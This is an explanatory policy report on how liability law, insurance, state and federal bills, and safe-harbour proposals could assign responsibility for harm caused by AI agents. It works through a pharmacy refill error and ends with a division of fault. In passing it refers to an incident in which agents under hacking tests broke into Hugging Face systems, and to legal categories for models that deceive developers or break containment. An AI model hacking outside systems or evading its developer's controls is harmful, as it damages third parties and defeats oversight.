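Legislators can also require insurance. An insurer able to pay a $10 billion claim would charge the firm at least $1 million a year for this risk. If the insurer dropped the charge for firms with the $100,000 safeguard, the firm would install it. Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, the premium makes the firm pay this year for the risk of a remote disaster.

Insurance preserves the incentive that liability creates only if the insurer can check how careful each firm is. If every firm pays the same premium, most of that incentive disappears, because a careless firm can pass its losses to the insurer without paying more. Cohen and Dehejia found a similar effect on American roads in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). Laws that made car insurance compulsory got more drivers insured, but deaths rose, probably because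 insured drivers took less care. An insurer of agents would need access to logs, test results and past incidents, and the right to charge more or refuse coverage.

The usual model for very large risks is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear power plants if one accident could ruin them. The owners of each American site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. After a serious accident, operators also give up some legal defences, so victims generally need not prove negligence.

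Since nuclear plant operators pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect members' plants. AI developers could set up a similar pool, but there are far fewer of them. If six developers each contributed $158 million, the pool would hold less than $1 billion. To raise $10 billion, each would have to promise about $1.7 billion.

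The cap is also a kind of subsidy. A company that will never owe more than a fixed sum has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that sum, and victims or taxpayers bear the remaining cost. The cleanup and compensation after Fukushima have cost Japan several times what the American pool could pay.

Insurers of ordinary business risks are wary of covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion then. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business whose policy contains one might not discover that it lacks cover until after its agent causes a loss.

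Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. An insurer can absorb a large claim from one company whose agent gives bad medical advice. But if a developer updates a model overnight and the same fault appears at 10,000 companies, all the claims arrive together. Logue's test suggests caution about strict liability for such losses, because insurance works badly when many policyholders can have losses at the same time.

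In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist AI cover through a start-up called Armilla. The policies pay legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits a tool whose known error rate rises over time. It would be less useful for an agent that broke into a server using abilities it already had when it was assessed.

### The bills in Congress

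Weil fears that some acts by agents would be criminal if a person committed them but would leave nobody liable today, as Stanciuc reports. That is a problem for the White House's position, because existing liability law can't replace safety rules in cases it doesn't reach. Several proposals would extend it:

| Proposal | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Developers answer for hacking if they lacked reasonable safeguards; operators answer for reckless hacking by agents they knowingly run | Announced on 1 October 2026; not law |
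| CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Developers answer for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | AI systems count as products; developers answer for defects, and deployers mainly for modifications and misuse | Introduced on 29 September 2025; not law |
| Paul Ohm's proposals | Injured people can sue over agents' cyberattacks, with strict liability for serious injury or death | Put to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 |

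The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

The *AI Agent Accountability Act* would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block offences. An incident like the Hugging Face breach would probably fall under the developer rule, since OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability at the time. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison, which would partly address the judgment-proof problem because a chief executive can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or escape it through the company's bankruptcy. But prison is a harsh penalty for failing to build reasonable safeguards when nobody agrees on which safeguards are reasonable.

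In MeriTalk's summary, the bill holds operators responsible for an agent that "recklessly causes" damage. Recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it, so courts would have to decide what it means for software. Hawley had earlier described a clearer rule, under which users are liable when they deploy agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill covers only hacking, so the doubled dose and the misdirected email would stay under existing law.

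The *CLAIM Act* (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Targeted News Service) goes further because it would not excuse careful developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. That suits cases involving agents, since the people they harm often have no contract with anyone involved. Its weakness, included in the table of mistakes above, is that if only the developer is liable, a deployer who sets careless permissions has less reason to be careful.

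The *AI LEAD Act* has the most detailed rules. According to Mondaq, it would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or broken promises about the product, or under strict liability. They would have four years to bring a claim. The Act would also cancel user terms that unreasonably limit liability. Deployers would be liable for unauthorised changes or intentional misuse, but could otherwise ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

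For the patient, this would settle the American argument over whether software is a product. But the pharmacy might leave the case, even though it could have checked tablet strengths itself, unless the patient had a separate claim against it. A pharmacy that owned its agent outright might still count as a developer, because in the text that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, "developer" includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered product for their own commercial use.

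Bexis (2025), a lawyer who blogs about drugs and medical devices under that pen name, criticises the bill for putting every kind of defect into one category and for treating any breach of the relevant safety rules as a defect. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed. That might compensate more people, but it can't deter harm that has already happened.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would help victims with purely financial losses, which US negligence law usually doesn't cover. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the losses covered by the bill include financial and reputational harm, and developers and deployers who both contributed to a harm would be jointly liable.

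LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident. For other losses from an agent's attack, he suggested amending the federal hacking law so consumers could sue developers and deployers. Limiting strict liability to the gravest harms makes sense if the worry is that it discourages useful work, because few useful tasks would justify a death. Ohm still expects existing law to help considerably. At the same hearing, he praised the common law's ability to adapt old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

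### Slow courts, open models and lost products

Courts often reach a decision years after the harm. By then the model may no longer be in use, and the judge's idea of reasonable care may be out of date. A firm can still act on a judgment it expects, but it gives less weight to distant costs. If compensation falls due after five years and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the approval step's $600,000 saving is worth about $373,000 today. The firm still buys the step if victims can trace all the harm, but the share they must trace for it to break even rises from one half to about 80%. A start-up that may not exist in five years will care even less. Interest on damages would help with established firms, and the delay is one of the better arguments for having some rules that apply before harm occurs.

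In simple cases, causation perhaps worries people more than it should. Lior argues that a court doesn't always have to look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the event itself may be enough to infer fault. The same reasoning would work for a box containing the wrong tablets, but not for a job applicant whom an agent rejected for no visible reason, or for a loss from an exchange between two companies' agents. Kolt notes that agents can keep far more detailed records than human workers do, so these cases should be easier to prove than their human equivalents if companies keep the records and courts can get them.

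Liability is harder to assign for open models because anyone can download one, change it and run it on their own computers, where the developer can neither repair it nor watch what it does. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in a cloud company's data centre and the agent harms another business. The Future of Life Institute would treat the original developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. But people often alter open models, and it is foreseeable that some will remove the safeguards. On this reading, the developer could remain liable for changes it could not prevent.

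The deployer is the more practical target for most harms because it chose to put the model to work and is usually easier to find than whoever released it. The original developer should still be liable for dangers it could have tested for before release, because that was its last chance to address them. Some developers will be abroad. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a US representative who can receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, but a foreign group that has already put its model online could ignore this requirement.

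The most common political objection is that lawsuits would hold back useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy, and several Republicans at the September hearing worried about falling behind China. Liability would impose some new costs on the economy, but other costs would only shift from victims to the companies that caused the harm. Switching off an agent that earns $1 million a year and does $2 million of damage to strangers would not be a loss to the economy.

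Medical implants offer a more worrying example. When a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each one. DuPont won nearly all the cases but stopped selling the material to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that patenting of implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Like DuPont, a model developer sells a general-purpose component to vendors in many industries. If it could owe billions over one hospital's agent, it might refuse to sell to hospitals.

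Liability can also encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits had been buying equipment that made treatment safer. Liability for deployers might similarly create a market for monitors and audit tools. Together, the two studies suggest that lawmakers should worry most about suppliers who earn little from a use of their product and can't control it.

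### Whether lawsuits have made anything safer

Nobody has measured whether liability makes AI agents safer. Medicine has the most evidence on liability, and it gives little support for relying on lawsuits instead of safety rules. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, and most found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care.

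One of the cleaner tests of liability comes from US military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue over their treatment. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber compared them with patients who could. Hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse by any measure in the study. The threat of lawsuits seems to have led to extra tests and procedures without improving patients' health.

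Other studies do find an effect. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable hospital injuries gradually rose in five states that capped compensation for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that had no new cap. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod found that such caps led to more complications in childbirth, but that complications fell after states stopped making the richest defendant pay for everyone else's share. A likely reason for the fall is that doctors had been relying on the hospital to pay. Rules that let a careless deployer leave the whole bill to a wealthy developer could similarly give deployers less reason to be careful.

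The record for consumer products is mixed too. In 1994, Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft over 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) linked several state limits on lawsuits to fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because safety products and medicines became cheaper.

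Polinsky and Shavell concluded in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability adds little safety for widely sold products, because regulators and wary customers already push manufacturers to make them safe. That reasoning applies poorly to agents, because the people they harm may not have chosen them. A customer who hears that a ladder breaks can buy another brand, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the breach, and patients don't choose the pharmacy's software. Most victims also can't prevent an agent from leaking an email the way a pilot can prevent a crash.

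A simpler explanation for the medical results may be that doctors bear little of the cost of their negligence. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined patients' records from New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. In the approval-step example, a firm that expected to pay for 2% of the harm would spend $300,000 to save $12,000. Most doctors are also insured, often at premiums that hardly depend on their own record. Liability would probably not deter much under those conditions, but it could work quite differently for an agent with good logs and an insurer that reads them. This is still a hopeful guess, since no industry has yet tested it on agents.

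Lawsuits can also help a profession learn how to prevent accidents. In 1985, American anaesthetists began to study closed malpractice claims and found that many deaths happened because nobody had noticed in time that a patient was short of oxygen. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and both deaths and insurance premiums fell, though better equipment introduced in the same years was part of the reason. The researchers could study the claims because insurers let them read the files. If companies settle claims over their agents in secret, each firm may learn from its own mistakes, but other firms won't be able to learn from them.

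## Should following a safety framework protect a company from lawsuits?

Suppose the vendor of the pharmacy's refill agent had published a rule that it would test any new model on 1,000 old prescriptions before moving customers to it. If the vendor ran the test and the agent still doubled the dose, the vendor would want to use the test in court as evidence that it had been careful. If it skipped the test, the patient's lawyer would want to tell the jury that the vendor broke its own rule.

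Courts can treat a rule like this as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. Legislators can turn it into a duty that regulators enforce, or make it the condition of a *safe harbour*, so that a company that follows the rule is not liable. Companies write these rules themselves, so each choice also affects what they will be willing to promise.

### Evidence of reasonable care

American courts' usual approach to industry custom goes back to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. A working radio would have picked up the weather warnings, but most tug companies did not supply one. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

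A jury may therefore consider custom, but a company cannot win just by showing that it did what its competitors do. If every vendor of pharmacy agents tests new models on old prescriptions, it will help this vendor to have done so too, but the patient can still argue that a cheap check on tablet strength would have stopped the order. Medicine is the main exception, since a doctor who follows accepted practice is usually not negligent. AI developers have a weak claim to the same treatment because they have no licensed profession behind them and their frameworks are only a few years old.

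Many courts also let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rule. The rule suggests that the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution practical, but it does not become the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store, and the trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's staff manual tended to show what the company recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may ask more of its staff than the law requires and that judges should not discourage this.

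The court's worry applies to AI frameworks. If the vendor's promise of 1,000 test prescriptions mainly helps people who sue the vendor, its lawyers may advise it to delete the number or to write that it "may" test new models. Patients would be no safer and might be worse off.

This problem is real but limited. A vendor that promises nothing must still take reasonable care, so it can be liable for skipping a cheap and obvious test. An internal email explaining why it dropped the rule could look worse to a jury than the broken promise. Companies have the most reason to stay silent about precautions that go beyond reasonable care, and Indiana's approach gives those precautions some protection.

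### A duty that regulators enforce

A statute can require companies to make at least some safety commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank report that compares state bills, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Three states have now passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

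| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but audits start in 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
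| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the laws have similar wording because Illinois closely followed the other two. A "very large" model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Only a handful of models exceed that today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The developer's location doesn't matter as long as people in the state can use the model.

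SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking its own promises can be illegal. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can also put cautious promises in the document that satisfies the statute and more ambitious ones in a separate document that the statute doesn't cover. OpenAI has both a *Frontier Governance Framework* and a *Preparedness Framework*, though it may have other reasons for keeping two.

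Illinois added the audit to check whether developers follow their published frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. But the audit tests only compliance, which is easy for a developer with a vague framework. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had kept all its promises even if they were far too weak.

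These laws hardly apply to ordinary agents at work. The pharmacy and the vendor did not train a very large model, so the laws give them no duties. The developer of the underlying model probably does have duties, but they concern catastrophic risk, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The doubled dose and the deleted PocketOS database fall far below those thresholds.

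Even the Hugging Face breach fits badly into California's list of reportable incidents. The list includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the breach injured nobody. The list also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A regulator could try to argue that some of the agents' behaviour met this test. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that the breach shows thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion are too high, since any reasonable person would want a company to report it.

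The laws give injured people little direct help. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation. The laws could help indirectly, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence, or as strong evidence of it, if the breach led to the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. That might help victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but the patient would find it hard to argue that legislators meant to prevent a mistake over tablets.

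Obeying a safety statute does not usually defeat a negligence claim either, because legislators tend to set a minimum standard. A developer that complied with all three laws could therefore still lose in court.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

Regulators can act on some broken promises without a special AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case over a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If the vendor advertised that it tested every new model on 1,000 prescriptions but had not done so, the FTC could act before any patient took a wrong dose.

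The FTC has enforced privacy policies in this way since the late 1990s, when no general federal law required most websites to have one. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of *Hooked on Phonics*. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented out data collected under the old promise. A developer that weakens its framework for future models is in a stronger position than Gateway was, since it has not broken a promise about anything customers already gave it. It would be more exposed if it kept advertising a safeguard it no longer used.

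Deception law works best on specific claims. It is hard to prove that a company failed to "strongly consider" a pause, which is all Anthropic promises in some situations. A company could also argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and ignore its threshold for biological weapons. SB 53 addresses that argument by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, whether or not any customer relied on them.

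The FTC's remedies are also poorly suited to the problem. After a first violation, the FTC usually gets an order telling the company to stop, and the company is fined only if it breaks that order. These fines can be large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after breaking an earlier privacy order. But in 2021 the US Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting money back for customers. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek penalties for a first violation.

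The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation. States have gone further by suing. California's suit against OpenAI includes a claim about broken safety promises, and Florida's includes one for deceptive practices. Mowshowitz noted in October that eight states suing OpenAI wanted an order barring further tests of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. Such an order would be much more drastic than making OpenAI correct a misleading statement.

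### The safe harbour that Illinois considered

Before Illinois passed SB 315, State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced a very different bill, SB 3444, on 4 February 2026. OpenAI supported it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes that support as a shift for OpenAI, which had mostly fought bills it found too strict.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's formal name, a developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" if it met three conditions:

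1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The doubled dose would not have met this definition, though an agent's hack of a hospital network could have if it seriously injured 100 patients.

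Oddly, this could have given a careless developer more protection when its agent hurt more people. If the agent had seriously injured 99 people, they could all have sued for negligence. If it had seriously injured 100, none of them could have won without proving recklessness or intent, as long as the developer had completed the required paperwork.

The paperwork requirements were light. The protocol had to include only a high-level summary of the developer's tests, its thresholds, the actions it "may take" at each threshold, and a few other matters. The developer chose the thresholds, and nobody had to approve them. The developer also had to state whether it would use outside assessors, but it didn't have to use them. On a natural reading, the developer would have kept the shield even if it stopped following its protocol the day after release.

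The bill also had shortcuts. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or by signing an agreement that gave a US federal agency access to evaluate its models. The models did not have to pass the evaluation.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on monitoring that would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so a developer liable for that harm should buy the monitoring. Under SB 3444, a developer that met the conditions would have saved money by skipping it, unless a court was likely to call that reckless. Promising extra safeguards in the protocol would also have given the developer more ways to break it before release and lose the protection, so a careful lawyer would have recommended a short protocol.

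Anthropic opposed the bill. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal for governments published in June, says that complying with a federal safety regime should not in itself give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's federal proposal that month included liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The institute considers this liability the hardest part of the proposal to define.

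SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. It went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and will expire when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless somebody revives it. Six weeks after it stalled, the governor signed SB 315, which requires developers to publish a similar document but gives them no immunity for doing so.

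### When a shield might be worth giving

The case for some kind of safe harbour is stronger than SB 3444 suggests. Under negligence law, a company learns what it should have done only after someone has been hurt, and often years after. A vendor might gladly pay for the tests a court would expect if it knew what they were. If it doesn't know, it may overspend on paperwork that looks good in court or stay out of medicine altogether, as DuPont did when it stopped supplying implant makers.

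Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as the one published by the federal standards agency NIST. Businesses must choose from a list of standards rather than write their own. No standard for AI agents is as well established yet, which is a reason for legislators to wait before offering AI companies a similar defence.

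American law on medical devices suggests that protection from lawsuits should depend on how thoroughly regulators reviewed the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe. Regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for that approval. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through a lighter review, which took an average of 20 hours. SB 3444 would have given developers strong protection without requiring any review.

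Fathom, a US nonprofit, proposes a middle option in which a government would license private bodies, called *independent verification organisations*, to test and certify AI systems. Companies could choose whether to apply. If someone later sued a certified company, the certificate would count in its favour, for example by creating a rebuttable presumption that the company had taken reasonable care.

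This is a clear improvement on SB 3444, because someone other than the company would judge its safety and the injured person could still win. If the refill agent had a certificate but its logs showed that the vendor had switched off the check on tablet strength, the patient could use those logs to rebut the presumption. The scheme could also cover vendors and deployers, whose mistakes cause many of the ordinary harms. Legislators could improve it further by withdrawing the presumption from any company that fails to keep its logs or hand them over. Otherwise, the patient might have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

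The biggest risk is that the verifiers will be too lenient, because companies would pay them and could switch if one was too strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many products that later failed. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, which would remove much of the temptation to be lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking at first, because an independent private market for it does not exist yet.

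A lenient verifier does more damage when a voluntary scheme offers legal benefits, because a bad certificate that would otherwise be useless then creates a presumption that makes the patient's case harder to win. It therefore seems sensible to check whether verifiers catch real faults before giving their certificates any weight in court.

### What Congress might do

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the same kind of verifier compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would have more duties the more they earn and spend. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI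 spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

An auditor, as in Illinois, would report whether the developer had substantially followed its own framework. A verifier would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government could also set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Verification and minimum requirements would together address the main weakness of the state laws, at least for the few companies that a verifier had to check.

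*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) might also help people who sue, although that is not its purpose. It would require a developer to publish a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days, and to keep the full version for as long as it has a model in use and for five years afterward. A claimant could ask a court for the full version, which might show that an auditor had warned the company about the fault that caused the harm.

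Anthropic has circulated a rival draft among members of Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The two differ most in what they let the government do about a dangerous model:

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Anthropic's draft, as leaked in October |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves |
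| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce can order it directly, and the developer can then challenge the order | Commerce has to persuade a federal judge |
| State laws on frontier AI | States could not add duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Overrides much the same laws, and also stops states from suspending a model |
| Ordinary injury claims | Generally applicable laws survive | State common law on liability survives, according to Anthropic |

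The last row matters most to the patient. Neither proposal offers developers a safe harbour, and under either one the patient could still sue the pharmacy, the vendor or the developer for negligence. But both would remove the states' power to make stricter rules for developers in advance.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm blocking it would do to its developer and users, but not the harm that leaving it in use might do to the public. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. According to CNA's *Anthropic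 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading laboratories had.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own June proposal, which suggested exploring licences for evaluators and opposed overriding state law without a rigorous federal regime. The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim praises its rules on company security, and it would require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which fits the Hugging Face breach. But the threshold for using its power to block models is very high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

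*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs a guard against abuse. He accepted that the bar for using that power must not be so high that nobody ever does.

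The FRONTIER Act is changing too. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it restricted state laws so broadly. The July bill barred states from adding duties in three narrower areas. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She has not released the full text.

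Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of the House and the Senate. Their majorities improve the chances of a version that keeps strong state laws, though President Trump could veto it.

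Technology companies would lose much of what they hoped to gain from a federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That complaint is fair for AI laws in general, but it is weak here because these laws put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

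Courts or officials would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. This is easy for incident reporting, where California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the bill's 72-hour one. It is harder when a state audits more companies, but only against their own promises, while a federal law has experts judge the safeguards of a few.

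## How would a claim run from an agent's mistake to compensation?

The doctor prescribed one 5 mg tablet a day, but the pharmacy posted 10 mg tablets labelled "one a day". Suppose the double dose made the patient faint and break a hip, at a cost of $200,000, made up of $150,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $50,000 for pain. The facts, sums and percentages in the pharmacy example are invented.

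The 5 mg tablets were out of stock. Without asking the doctor, the clinic's agent wrote that 10 mg tablets were acceptable if the patient took half a tablet a day. The vendor's software cut the message to fit a short field, so the refill agent received only "10 mg tablets acceptable". The pharmacy's rules required a pharmacist to approve any change of strength, but a manager had switched that step off because it slowed down refills. At first, the patient knows none of this and has only the pharmacy's name on the label.

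### Getting the logs

The patient first has to preserve the evidence, including the box and the remaining tablets. Within days, a lawyer writes to the pharmacy and the clinic to stop them from deleting records, asks which vendor and developer they use, and writes to those companies too.

The letter should name the records the lawyer wants, including both companies' versions of each message, the history of who changed the agent's settings, and staff messages about the agent. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a company that has received this letter can hardly claim it didn't foresee one. It then has to suspend automatic deletion, including at any cloud host. If the pharmacy lodged hashes with its insurer, the lawyer should ask for those too.

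If the companies won't share their logs, an American patient has to sue, and can then demand documents from the defendants and subpoena anyone else who holds them. Germany has no general procedure for demanding documents before a lawsuit, and its draft law implementing the EU directive would not create one, according to Mondaq. But once a plausible case is under way, a German court could order a defendant to compile new documents. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) adds that courts may require evidence in an understandable form. Both powers would help a patient who would otherwise receive a million lines of raw logs.

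The patient's expert then compares the clinic's records with the vendor's. They show that the clinic sent the word "half" and that the vendor's software received it and then lost it. The pharmacy's settings history shows who switched off the approval step and when.

### The failed precaution and the cause

The patient now has to use that history to show what each company should have done differently. The case against the pharmacy is the easiest to make, because the pharmacy had thought of the precaution itself and then dropped it. The vendor could have made its software reject messages over the length limit, although it may reply that its manual warned customers about the limit. The clinic's agent should have asked the doctor. Nobody has found anything the developer should have done differently, since the model acted on the message it received.

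The patient also has to prove causation, which means showing that the precaution would have stopped the tablets from reaching the patient and that the tablets caused the fall. The first is likely here because a pharmacist would have seen 10 mg next to a prescription for 5 mg. On the second, the pharmacy may blame the patient's age or another medicine. A blood-pressure reading taken in the ambulance might settle that dispute, but an agent's log can't.

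The pharmacy may also argue that the patient should have noticed the new strength on the box. If a jury assigned the patient 10% of the fault, most American states would reduce the award to $180,000. The sums below assume that the jury assigned the patient none.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose the jury divides the fault like this:

| Company | Share of the fault | Share of the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
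| Pharmacy | 50% | $100,000 |
| Vendor | 30% | $60,000 |
| Clinic | 20% | $40,000 |
| Developer | 0% | $0 |

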